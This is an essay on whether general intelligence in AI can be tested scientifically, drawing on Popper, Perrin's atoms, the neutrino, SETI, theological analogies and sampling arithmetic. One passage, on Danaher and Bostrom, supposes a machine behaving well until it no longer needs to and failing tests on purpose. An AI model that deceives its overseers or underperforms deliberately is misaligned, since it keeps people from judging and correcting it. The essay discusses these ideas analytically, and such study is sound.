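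Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use "Generality Debt" to mean putting off decisions about what kind of generality is wanted. They list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts and its capacity to be trained on any task. A system might improve on one of these and get worse on another. They conclude that researchers should define specific, measurable properties before arguing that those properties are desirable.

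This is good advice, but it gives no reason to wait, since a researcher who followed it would start defining and measuring kinds of generality right away. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a better account of AGI that avoids the traps, though they doubt it would go far enough, because the word's use in the wider culture encourages hype. They want the field to pursue many goals by many routes, and they mention that it neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades for reasons that turned out to be misguided. That history is a reason to be cautious about closing down any line of research early, including research on AGI.

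### Is there really no test?

Researchers have no agreed test for general intelligence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a scale of capability levels, the psychology of human abilities or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose and scored all of these definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are open to dispute, but they vary enough to support the premise that there is no agreed test.

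It doesn't support the stronger premise that there is no test. Most of the definitions gave an answer, and the economic ones at least indicate what evidence is missing. Early thermometers disagreed too. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked to match at the freezing and boiling points of water gave different readings in between, and physicists worked out what temperature was partly by studying such differences. Aguilera Briones would reply that rival definitions of AGI refer to different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. If so, scientists have several things to test instead of one.

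Some tests can count against general intelligence without being able to establish it. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system should meet, and a set of tests for them. If the requirements are right, a system that fails the tests lacks something essential, but passing them doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent. A pass means nothing if the system's designers knew the individual tests. Popper took roughly the same view of all scientific theories, which he thought tests could refute but never prove.

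People have also tried to state what we would see if humans lacked general intelligence. A contributor to the forum thread *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* expected that we would generalise worse and that animals would often do things we could not understand. An octopus, for instance, might reliably benefit from a sequence of actions, and no amount of study would reveal why. The contributor says that we can in fact always work out why animals do what they do. "Always" is too strong, and we may not notice the clever things that we fail to understand. But the contributor has named observations that would count against humans having general intelligence, which the detection-first view implies is impossible.

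Two of the people who had left AGI aside later changed their approach. One was Holloway, who wrote in Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024) that experiments had made AGI "scientifically respectable". He based this on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet that require no special knowledge but make the solver find a new rule each time. Humans solved about 85 percent and the best program about 30 percent. Holloway argued that a solver who derives new principles acts like a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will stop. No algorithm can do this, so he took people's success as strong evidence that the mind isn't an algorithm.

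Three months later OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the puzzles at its most expensive setting, and later models have scored highly on a harder sequel, ARC-AGI-2. These models are all computer programs, so the puzzles can't have needed a halting oracle. Holloway was wrong about what human success on them showed but right that the subject had become testable, and his own prediction was among those the results refuted. The test existed only because Chollet had worked out a definition of intelligence in 2019 and then built puzzles to fit it.

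After worrying about definitions, Ng proposed a test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A machine or a skilled professional is given a computer with internet access and several days to work. A judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The judge keeps the task secret beforehand so that nobody can tune a model to it, and the machine passes if it works as well as the human. Ng would be pleased if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype. He had once hoped to avoid hype by leaving the question alone, but he now thinks measurement is a better way to avoid it.

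### What counts as science

The other premise, that science studies only what observation can test, needs a criterion for telling science from everything else. Philosophers call this the demarcation problem. Most people in this debate have Popper's answer, falsifiability, in mind, but it doesn't support the advice to leave untestable ideas alone. Popper was inclined to think that scientific discovery is impossible without faith in ideas that are "purely speculative" and sometimes quite hazy. He called such ideas metaphysical and thought that some of them become testable as science grows, giving atomism and the motion of the Earth as examples. On this account, general intelligence might be outside science today and still be worth scientists' attention.

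Most specialists now agree that falsifiability does not work as a complete criterion of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. One difficulty is that it is too permissive. The claim that the Earth is flat is very easy to falsify, but it is not good science.

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that no criterion for separating science from non-science wins general assent, and that none should. He recounts that Aristotle made certainty the mark of science. Until about the start of the seventeenth century, the prevailing opinion was that mathematical astronomy didn't qualify, because astronomers guessed at models of the planets' motions and compared the predictions with the sky. In the nineteenth century, some thinkers held that scientific theories must deal only with observable entities. Others,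 including William Whewell and Charles Sanders Peirce, rejected that rule and thought the decisive test of a theory was whether it made surprising predictions that came true.

Laudan concluded that we should drop words like "unscientific". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci quotes this conclusion to argue against it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* reports that work on the problem has since revived. But the detection-first view faces a problem even if we keep such words. Hansson (2025) notes that there is much more agreement on particular cases than on general criteria. Astrology is an easy case under almost any criterion, but general intelligence isn't, so a critic can't exclude it just by appealing to a definition of science. The critic has to show what is wrong with particular claims about it, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do.

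### Looking requires something to look for

Even with both premises repaired, the advice to wait for evidence would still be circular. Researchers usually find evidence by looking for it, and to do that they need at least a provisional idea of what they are looking for. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that concepts determine which phenomena scientists try to explain and what they count as evidence. Suppose a model passes a medical exam and also writes a decent sonnet. A researcher with no concept of general ability would see two unrelated facts. She would have had little reason to try both tasks on the same model, or to wonder whether skill at one predicts skill at the other.

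The provisional concept can be rough. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner writes that AGI was a helpful direction to gesture in twenty years ago, when machines were far from it. She now prefers narrower descriptions, such as AI that is as adaptable as humans, or AI that fully automates AI research. On her account, the vague term is useful while there is nothing to detect, and people replace it as the machines get closer. The detection-first view wrongly reverses this order by leaving the concept aside until there is something to detect.

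A defender might answer that AI has done very well without settling any of this. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, agrees that AI's remarkable abilities came mostly from trial and error rather than theory, and that early researchers worked on particular skills such as reasoning and language without a shared definition of intelligence. This shows that progress doesn't require an *agreed* concept, but not that people made progress by ignoring the idea, since DeepMind and OpenAI both named AGI as their goal.

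A lot also depends on how much evidence counts as "plausible". If plausibility requires direct detection, the rule would have excluded some of the best physics of the last two centuries. If it requires only a decent reason to take the idea seriously, general intelligence in the sense of broad learning ability has surely passed already, given the gap between people and chimpanzees. General intelligence may fail some standard in between, and some cases from the history of science suggest where that standard would have to lie.

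### Atoms

John Dalton used atoms to explain chemical proportions in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and physicists later used them to explain the behaviour of gases. Ernst Mach, the Austrian physicist and philosopher, still regarded them as a useful way of thinking rather than as real things. When people spoke of atoms, he is said to have asked, "Have you seen one?" Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, wanted to base the science on energy instead of atoms.

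Jean Perrin did the experiments that ended most of the resistance, starting in 1908. If a gas consists of molecules in random motion, it should get thinner with height in a predictable way, and Perrin reasoned that tiny solid grains suspended in water should do the same. The number of grains n at height h should be

n(h) = n(0) · exp(−m g h N / RT),

where m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration of gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. Perrin prepared grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, about 0.2 micrometres in radius, and counted them under a microscope at four levels 30 micrometres apart. The counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. He could measure everything in the formula except N, which came out at about 7 × 10²³.

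A single value might have been an accident of the method, but Perrin also calculated N from how far the grains wandered, using a formula that Albert Einstein had derived in 1905 by assuming that molecules exist. Other estimates came from radioactivity, the blue of the sky and the light given off by hot bodies. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin compared about a dozen estimates, all between roughly 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. If there were no molecules to count, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence. Ostwald had accepted atoms in print by 1909, but Mach never fully did.

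Perrin's very different methods gave nearly the same answer, whereas the definitions of AGI that Aguilera Briones compared gave several answers about the same machines. Perrin's theory predicted that his methods would all yield the same number, but no theory of general intelligence makes such a prediction for tests of AGI. The comparison with atoms best fits claims about a single hidden mechanism behind broad ability, which are in something like the position of claims about atoms before 1908. It fits broad ability itself less well, because we can observe directly that a person can do many things.

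Einstein and Perrin first assumed that atoms existed, then used that assumption to work out what to measure. If physicists had taken Mach's question as a rule about what to study, nobody would have had a reason to count the grains.

### The neutrino

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, every electron from the same kind of decay should have the same energy, but in 1914 James Chadwick found that their energies varied continuously. To test whether the slower electrons had lost energy inside the sample, Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat from a radioactive form of bismuth in 1927. If the energy had been trapped there, the heat would have been about 1 million electronvolts per decay, but they found only about a third of that.

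Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved in beta decay. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen neutral particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that it would interact with matter so rarely that there was no practical way to observe it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, using tanks of water next to a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. A neutrino (strictly an antineutrino) that struck a proton produced two flashes of light a few microseconds apart. They recorded about three such events an hour, in line with the theory's prediction.

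For 26 years, physicists worked with a particle that nobody had detected and that good physicists thought nobody could. A defender of the detection-first view would say that the missing energy was plausible evidence all along. That seems right, but then the standard for studying something is a fact that needs explaining and a hypothesis that would explain it. General intelligence meets that standard too, since scientists need to explain why humans, unlike other apes, can learn almost anything and why a single AI model can do so many different tasks. But the hypothesis of general intelligence is less precise than Pauli's. He knew how much energy was missing and that his particle had no electric charge, and later theory predicted how often it should strike a proton, whereas nobody can say in advance how often a machine with general intelligence should succeed at a new task.

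### Extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the hardest case, because it has never found anything. In 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed looking for radio signals near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen emits. The following year Frank Drake pointed a telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson mocked the new science of extraterrestrial life, which he said "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists", nearly the same objection that the detection-first view raises about general intelligence. In 1993 the US Congress ended NASA's search about a year after it had begun.

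Scientists still disagree about SETI's standing, but its failed searches do provide evidence. In 2017 the Breakthrough Listen project reported finding no artificial signals from 692 nearby stars. If one star in a hundred had a transmitter of the kind the project could detect, and the stars were a fair sample, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁶⁹², or about one in a thousand. The result is therefore strong evidence against that hypothesis, but not against a great many others. Jason Wright and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the fraction of possibilities searched by then was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub relative to the Earth's oceans.

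Unlike researchers on general intelligence, SETI researchers say beforehand what they would count as a detection, typically a signal confined to a very narrow band of frequencies, which no known natural source produces. They don't have to define intelligence, because in practice they look for transmitters. In other respects, general intelligence is much easier to study, because the candidates are here, they answer questions, and an examiner can test them again on something harder. If it is reasonable to spend decades searching for transmitters that may not exist, it is hard to object to testing machines that already write software and prove theorems.

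### Black holes

In *Is AI Alignment a Pseudoscience?*, a forum thread about research on making AI safe, an AI researcher asked whether the whole field was "a fictional-world-building exercise" and how anyone could falsify it. One participant compared the research to physicists' reasoning about black holes, which applies laws learned from milder conditions to extreme ones. Karl Schwarzschild found the solution of Einstein's equations that describes a black hole in 1916, but astronomers had no strong candidate until the early 1970s. By analogy, one can take the mathematics of decision-making, suppose that a machine has found the best possible strategy, and ask what it would do.

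Another participant replied that the comparison requires "an equivalent to the laws of physics", and that despite a lot of effort nobody had found any specific laws of AGI. The defender said that the general laws of computation would serve. The critic's answer, which seems to me decisive, was that perfect rationality isn't computable, so every real machine falls short of it, and there are many ways of falling short. We can therefore learn rather little about any particular machine from knowing the ideal. By contrast, Einstein's equations had already passed tests on Mercury's orbit and on starlight bending round the Sun, and they describe how real stars collapse.

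So people who study AGI can't claim the confidence that physicists had in black holes before seeing one. Other participants in the thread readily admitted this, and called the work alchemy before chemistry, or "proto- not pseudo-science". One argued for doing it anyway, because a field meant to make superintelligent machines safe will be irrelevant by the time anyone has experimental data on how they behave. That argument works only for someone who thinks the danger is real, and it doesn't make the research more rigorous. But it does identify a danger in waiting for evidence that didn't exist with the neutrino.

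## Comparisons with God's attributes

Critics who think the comparison with atoms is too favorable often propose a comparison with God instead. In a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of runaway AI "Religion 2.0". According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment". These are independent criticisms, the first of the people who hold the belief and the second of the belief itself.

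People confuse two complaints about general intelligence, one about the claim itself and one about the people who believe it. Pinker was criticizing the claim when he wrote that some definitions of AGI amount to an "omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant" power. Others mostly criticize the believers.

### The congregation

In *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher known for defending intelligent design, calls AGI an idol and compares its admirers to apocalyptic sects that keep predicting a new order and explaining why it is late. The futurist Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024, and Dembski says he is eager for one called *The Singularity is Here*. Kelly (2017) argued that the expected takeover by superhuman AI rests on five assumptions without evidence, and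 that this made the belief "more akin to a religious belief". In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the writer Venkatesh Rao called AGI an "eschatological leap of faith" (eschatology is religious doctrine about death and the end of the world). He added that the firmest believers also tend to think they are the smartest people around and to want to live forever.

Some of this is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Johannes Kepler's search for God's geometry in the sky led him to fit the planets' orbits between the five regular solids, which was wrong, and later to three laws of planetary motion that astronomers still teach. He was equally pious both times, so we can't use his piety to judge which theory was right.

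The believers' habits matter to anyone relying on their word. If the only reason to expect AGI is that confident engineers expect it, it's relevant that some of them also hope it will save them from dying. But those hopes have no bearing on a result that an outsider can check, such as a proof in Lean.

Dembski partly concedes that calling AGI an idol does not show it is impossible. He writes that its power as an idol lies in people's faith that it is attainable, not in whether it actually is. To show that AGI is unattainable, he needs a separate argument, that the mind is not a mechanism. If that argument failed and somebody built AGI, worshipping it might still be foolish. Kelly likewise allowed that the claims he called religious "might be true in the future".

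Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make a better complaint, because theirs is about the grounds for believing in the Singularity, the predicted point at which machines overtake us and then rapidly improve themselves. They found neither a rational argument nor empirical evidence for it, so they classed its believers as fideists, people who believe on faith alone. A lack of grounds is a good reason not to believe something, but a poor reason to believe the opposite, and their verdict has to change if evidence turns up.

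Critics can also apply the religious label to the sceptics. In *Singularitarians, atheists, and why the problem with artificial intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi (2015) criticises two churches, one that believes in the Singularity and one, the "AItheists", that believes there are things computers cannot do. He does not side with the first church, since he calls true AI "utterly implausible" in *Should we be afraid of AI?*. If both sides are churches, the label can't help anyone choose between them.

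### Power without limits

Some people describe AI in terms that theologians use for God. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who founded an AI church called Way of the Future, spoke of machines that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything".

Kelly objects that nothing physical is known to be infinite, so intelligence presumably isn't either, and he asks what evidence we have that its limit is above human intelligence. He overstates the premise, because cosmologists don't know whether space is finite, but he is right that intelligence is limited in any machine made from a finite amount of matter. We can't infer from this where the limit is, just as knowing the speed of light doesn't help much in predicting the speed of cars.

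Philosophers of religion have asked for centuries what "can do anything" could mean, and much of their work applies to machines too. Their best-known puzzle, the paradox of the stone, is whether an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for it to lift. If it can't make the stone, there is something it can't do, and if it can, then apparently it can't lift the stone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* points out that the second conclusion doesn't follow, because a being that could make the stone but never does can still lift every stone there is. The paradox is a problem only for a being that is necessarily omnipotent at all times, as God is traditionally held to be.

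A similar puzzle shows that no machine can do everything. Suppose a machine called M has to answer yes or no to the question "Will M answer no to this question?" If M answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is wrong because it did. A second machine that watches M can give the right answer, so M must fail a task that another system can do. We can write the same kind of question about the second machine, or about a person, and nobody would conclude from her failure that she lacks general intelligence.

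Most theologians long ago gave up the idea that God can do anything, including the logically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* defines omnipotence as maximal power, meaning that no possible being has more power overall. Even a being with maximal power, which is much more than general intelligence requires, may be unable to do something that a weaker one can. For example, if free choices have no outside cause, only Plato can bring about his own free decision to write a dialogue.

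The entry also explains why we can't measure power just by counting the things a being can do. A being that could move a feather into infinitely many positions but couldn't move a boulder would not be omnipotent. Similarly, a calculator with unlimited memory could do infinitely many sums and still be narrow, so a list of tasks has to be varied as well as long.

Shrinking the list of tasks to fit the candidate is also a mistake. Suppose a being is omnipotent if it can do everything that it is possible for *that being* to do. Philosophers' counterexample is McEar, an imaginary being who by his nature can only scratch his ear, yet counts as omnipotent under this definition. Similarly, if general intelligence meant competence at whatever a system is capable of doing, a thermostat would have it. Goldfeder and colleagues suspected that people make a similar mistake when they call themselves general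 because they can do what humans do. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tasks for some other reason, such as what employers need, and then testing who can do them.

### The invisible gardener

A claim can also become untestable gradually, through one excuse after another. In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), Flew describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing with flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other says there is no gardener. They keep watch, but nobody comes. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer then says the gardener is also intangible, silent and scentless. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

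Antony Flew, a British philosopher, reasoned that to assert something is to deny its opposite. If a speaker would not accept anything as evidence for the opposite, he has denied nothing and so asserted nothing. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". One or two qualifications can be harmless. For example, people could not see H. G. Wells's invisible man, but they could still touch and smell him. Flew ended by asking believers what would have to happen for them to give up their belief.

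It is worth asking people who believe in AGI what would count as evidence against it. Suppose somebody says that a model can do any office job, and it then gets the accounts wrong. He blames poor instructions. When it fails again with better ones, he says that it needed more time, then better tools, then next year's version. Each excuse may be correct, since engineers do fix such problems. But unless he will at some point accept that the model can't do the job, no failure can count against his claim, as with the claim that there is an intangible gardener. Chen and colleagues make a claim that can be tested, because they listed what a machine has to do at each tier. If leading models had failed at conversation or olympiad problems, that would have been evidence against their claim.

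In *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends claims about AI risk much as some theists defend belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering that looks pointless doesn't show that God has no good reason for it, because we may not be able to grasp his reasons. Bostrom holds that a machine's good behaviour doesn't show that it is safe, because a clever machine might behave well until it no longer needs to. Danaher's comparison is about danger, but somebody could argue similarly about ability by saying that a machine failed a test on purpose. Machines might sometimes do that, and researchers can look for signs of it. But if somebody explains *every* failure this way, no test result can count against the machine's ability.

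Sceptics are just as capable of making excuses. Dembski writes that recent advances are each specific to one domain, such as driving, game playing or text generation. But people use text for contracts, computer code, proofs and love letters. If all of that is a single domain, a machine could do most office work and still count as narrow. Rao compares the hope for AGI to the belief that better aeroplanes will eventually turn into a time machine. The comparison would be apt if AGI meant unlimited intelligence. But a model that learns a new kind of task has a wider range, and fewer tasks left if the list is finite, whereas a better aeroplane is no closer to travelling in time.

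Feser holds that a machine could imitate intelligence perfectly without having any. This is almost the reverse of Flew's story, in which nobody ever sees the gardener at work. A sceptic who takes Feser's view is like someone who watches a person weed, water and prune, and denies that this is a real gardener. Feser did not mean his view as a forecast, so it can't be used to predict what any machine will fail to do.

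A weakness of Flew's question is that he asked for a *disproof*, when few beliefs outside mathematics can be disproved. The theologian Basil Mitchell made roughly this point in the symposium that *Antony Flew on religious language* describes. He imagined a member of a wartime resistance who meets a stranger, trusts him, and later sees him apparently helping the enemy. The man admits that this counts against the stranger but goes on trusting him. He is still making an assertion. We can ask him how much each apparent betrayal lowers his confidence, and if the answer is always "not at all", Flew's complaint applies again.

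### The road to the Celestial City

John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, identified a claim that nobody can disprove but that people might still find to be true. He was answering the logical positivists, who held that a statement about the world has no meaning unless observation could in principle verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* retells his parable of two men travelling along the same road. One believes that it leads to the Celestial City, the other that it leads nowhere. They interpret the same adventures differently, but when they turn the last corner, one of them will have been right all along. Similarly, people will be able to verify that there is an afterlife of the right kind if one exists, but nobody will be around to find out if it doesn't.

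"AGI will one day exist", like "There is a black swan", can be confirmed but not refuted. If nobody has built AGI yet, someone still could. Popper's extreme example of such a claim was that there exists a spell which summons the Devil. In a passage quoted in *Karl Popper summoning demons*, he admits that he could easily have widened his criterion of science to include such claims, but he chose not to.

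The travellers differ from people who disagree about AGI in two ways, though. Hick says that his travellers expect the same things along the road and disagree only about where it ends. People who disagree about AGI usually expect different things along the way, such as whether next year's models will manage a week's work without help. They can also put a date on their predictions. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, calls it almost certain that machines will surpass our intelligence "eventually", and quite possible that they will do so within our lifetimes. No experience could refute the claim about "eventually", but a prediction such as "By the end of 2040, one machine will do 475 of these 500 tasks" could be checked on the first day of 2041.

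Hick could also assume that both men would recognise the Celestial City when they saw it, but AI researchers can't assume that they would all recognise AGI. Chen and colleagues think that we already have it, while others think that the same models are only a step towards it.

### The teapot and the dragon

When nobody can disprove a claim, the burden of proof still lies with the person who makes it. Bertrand Russell argued this in *Is There a God?* (1952), an essay that the magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never published. He imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could disprove that it existed, but if he went on to say that it was therefore presumptuous to doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

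So being unable to prove that AGI is impossible is no reason to believe in it. But anyone who claims that it is impossible must also give a reason, including Dembski, who says that AGI will "now and ever remain" science fiction. The teapot and general intelligence also differ in how likely they are to begin with. We know of no way for a teapot to have got into that orbit, but we at least know that humans can learn a very wide range of tasks with a physical brain.

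The astronomer Carl Sagan tells a version of the story in *The Dragon In My Garage*. He claims to keep a fire-breathing dragon in his garage, but his visitor sees only a ladder, some paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. When the visitor offers to put flour on the floor to catch its footprints, Sagan says that it floats. He also says that its fire gives off no heat for a sensor to detect and that paint won't stick to it. Sagan thought the sensible response was to provisionally reject the claim that the dragon exists and stay open to new evidence.

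People who retell the story often leave out the part where evidence appears. If footprints form in the flour while the visitor watches, and the sensor goes off the scale, he has to admit that something is there, but somebody may have faked footprints that appear only when no sceptic is looking. In AI, a high score on questions that were already on the internet is like the footprints that no sceptic saw form. The Riemann proof is more like the ones that form while the visitor watches, because anyone can check it in Lean.

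### What a failed search is worth

The dragon's owner keeps adding excuses because a failed search makes the dragon less probable. Suppose that the visitor initially gives the dragon a probability of 0.5, and that his search would find a real dragon 80 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If he finds nothing, either he missed a real dragon, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or there is no dragon, which had a probability of 0.5. The probability that the dragon exists is now 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

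In general, if p is the starting probability and d is the chance that the search would find the thing if it existed, the probability after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the claim implies that no search could find the thing, d is zero and the probability stays at p. The table starts from 0.5 and assumes that repeated searches are independent.

| Chance that a search would find it | Probability after one failed search | After ten failed searches |
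|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.17 | 0.0000001 |
| 50 percent | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 10 percent | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even weak searches add up, so the silence from other stars is some evidence against intelligent life there. The owner gains little by making his dragon undetectable, because that dragon shouldn't start at 0.5, as it does in the bottom row. Suppose the visitor's original 0.5 was made up of 0.49 for dragons that a thorough search would certainly find and 0.01 for dragons that no search could find. After a thorough search fails, only the 0.01 remains, alongside the 0.5 for no dragon, so the probability of any dragon falls to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02.

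An exam can test a single machine for general ability. If a machine with the ability would pass 80 percent of the time and a machine without it never would, a fail lowers an undecided examiner's probability that the machine has it from 0.5 to 0.17. If someone defending the machine's general ability then says that it need not show up in any exam, later fails won't count against that claim, but the defender has also given up any reason to expect the machine to be useful.

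### Decades of disappointment

Some believers in general intelligence care about failed searches for it, which they shouldn't if it were an article of faith. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took dangerous AGI seriously and wrote for LessWrong, a forum that critics often have in mind when they talk about a church. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong (2014) argued there that people should believe in general intelligence less than researchers did in 1956, when AI began as a field. Those researchers had expected general intelligence from the beginning, but they got narrow systems. Programs had won at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and cars could steer through traffic but do little else.

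How far the absence of general machines should lower the estimate that they are feasible depends on how soon they should have arrived. An estimate of 50 percent falls to 44 percent if feasible machines had a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2014, and to 17 percent if they had an 80 percent chance. Optimists who expected early success should therefore lower their estimates the most. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could not.

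Armstrong dismissed the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting here, because they rule out only competence in all environments, which nobody needs. He worried instead that a generalist might be a poor way to get anything done, and he described a world in which this would be true. Minds there have social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100, and a mind's power is the product of its three scores. If minds scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the most powerful of the three. If combining a social specialist and a spatial specialist in one brain produces only (21, 21, 5), because they interfere with each other, the combined mind has a power of 2,205, less than either specialist had alone.

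Unlike the believer in the invisible gardener, Armstrong has said what the world would be like if general intelligence were a bad bet, and people can check whether it is like that. One reader offered evidence from evolution, saying that humans learned to specialise in chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal built for them. Armstrong granted that people are extremely successful, but pointed out that society needed a long time and a lot of accumulated knowledge to get this far.

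He used evidence to revise his beliefs about how hard general intelligence is to build and how well it works, but he remained convinced that it is possible. A critic might say that a believer would. If narrow chess programs were a reason to lower the estimate in 2014, a single model that writes code, drafts letters and helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is now a reason to raise it. Anyone who accepts the first adjustment but refuses the second is treating general intelligence as a matter of faith, though not in the way Dembski meant.

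The comparison with God therefore depends on which claim about AGI somebody is making. Dembski quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky". That description has no stated limit, and no test could count against it. The company's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". Once somebody fixes a list of jobs and a standard for each, an examiner can test whether a machine meets those standards, but nobody could run such a test for the gardener. If OpenAI kept changing the list after seeing the results, the charter's claim would be untestable too.

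## Whether a finite number of tests can show generality

Even with a list of jobs and a standard for each, an examiner can't test every task, because "most economically valuable work" covers an enormous number of them. A test usually has a few hundred. Inferring performance on the rest from those few hundred is a sampling problem, and part of it has an exact answer.

### What 300 tasks can show

Suppose an examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a task distribution, which is a list of possible tasks with a weight on each, and the machine passes all of them. If the machine fails a fraction f of the distribution, the probability of this result is

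(1 − f)³⁰⁰.

At f = 1 percent, a machine has about a 0.049 chance of passing all 300 tasks, and at higher failure rates the chance is smaller. If a machine passes them all, the examiner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most about 1 percent of the distribution. This holds whether there are ten thousand possible tasks or ten billion. A machine that only looked up stored answers would need to have stored nearly all of them to do this well.

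The conclusion applies only to the distribution that the tasks came from. Suppose they came from the work of a general office, where tax returns make up 0.5 percent of the tasks, and the machine gets every tax return wrong but everything else right. It has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 tasks, which is the chance that the sample includes no tax returns. If an accountancy firm whose work is 40 percent tax returns buys the machine, it will fail 40 percent of its tasks there, even though the examiner's statement about the office was true.

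| Share of the distribution that the machine always fails | Chance that it passes all 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent |

If no task is more than r times as common in a new distribution of tasks as in the old one, the failure rate there is at most r times the old rate. For example, a machine that fails 1 percent of the office's tasks will fail at most 3 percent in a workplace where no task is more than three times as common. Tax returns became 80 times as common, and 80 times 0.5 percent is 40 percent.

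An examiner who worries about this can draw tasks from each domain separately. A test of 1,000 tasks could include five from each of 200 domains, and the machine would fail the tax returns. But the test can't reveal a weakness in a domain that nobody listed. Drawing tasks at random is also hard, because nobody has a complete list of office tasks. People who write benchmarks tend to choose questions that are easy to mark, so a benchmark is rarely a random sample of the work that its name suggests.

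### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s, limit how close anyone can get to a machine that does well whatever the weights.

A learner sees the backs of seven cards, each black or white, and guesses the colour of an eighth. There are 256 ways to colour the eight cards, and exactly two of them fit whatever the learner has seen, one with a black eighth card and one with a white. If all 256 are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. Someone who expects a run of black cards to continue does no better than someone who expects it to end. The theorems show more generally that if every possible problem has equal weight, all methods of learning do equally well, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

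The equal weights matter, though. Suppose that half the time somebody has made all eight cards the same colour, and the rest of the time all 256 colourings are equally likely. A learner who guesses that the eighth card matches the seventh is right 75 percent of the time, and one who guesses the opposite is right 25 percent of the time. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2019 passage in which François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues that the tasks that matter in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, aren't spread evenly over all possible tasks.

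Yampolskiy nevertheless argues that people lack general intelligence, because he calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He borrows LeCun's example of cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a scrambled order. The child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the scrambled signal would contain the same information. Like LeCun's argument about memory, the example counts only against universality. Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI could escape the theorems by choosing among many algorithms, but a program that does this is itself an algorithm, and would be right about the eighth card half the time like any other.

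### A formula for universal intelligence

If equal weights make every learner equal, the obvious remedy is to use unequal ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e), summed over every environment e in E.

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
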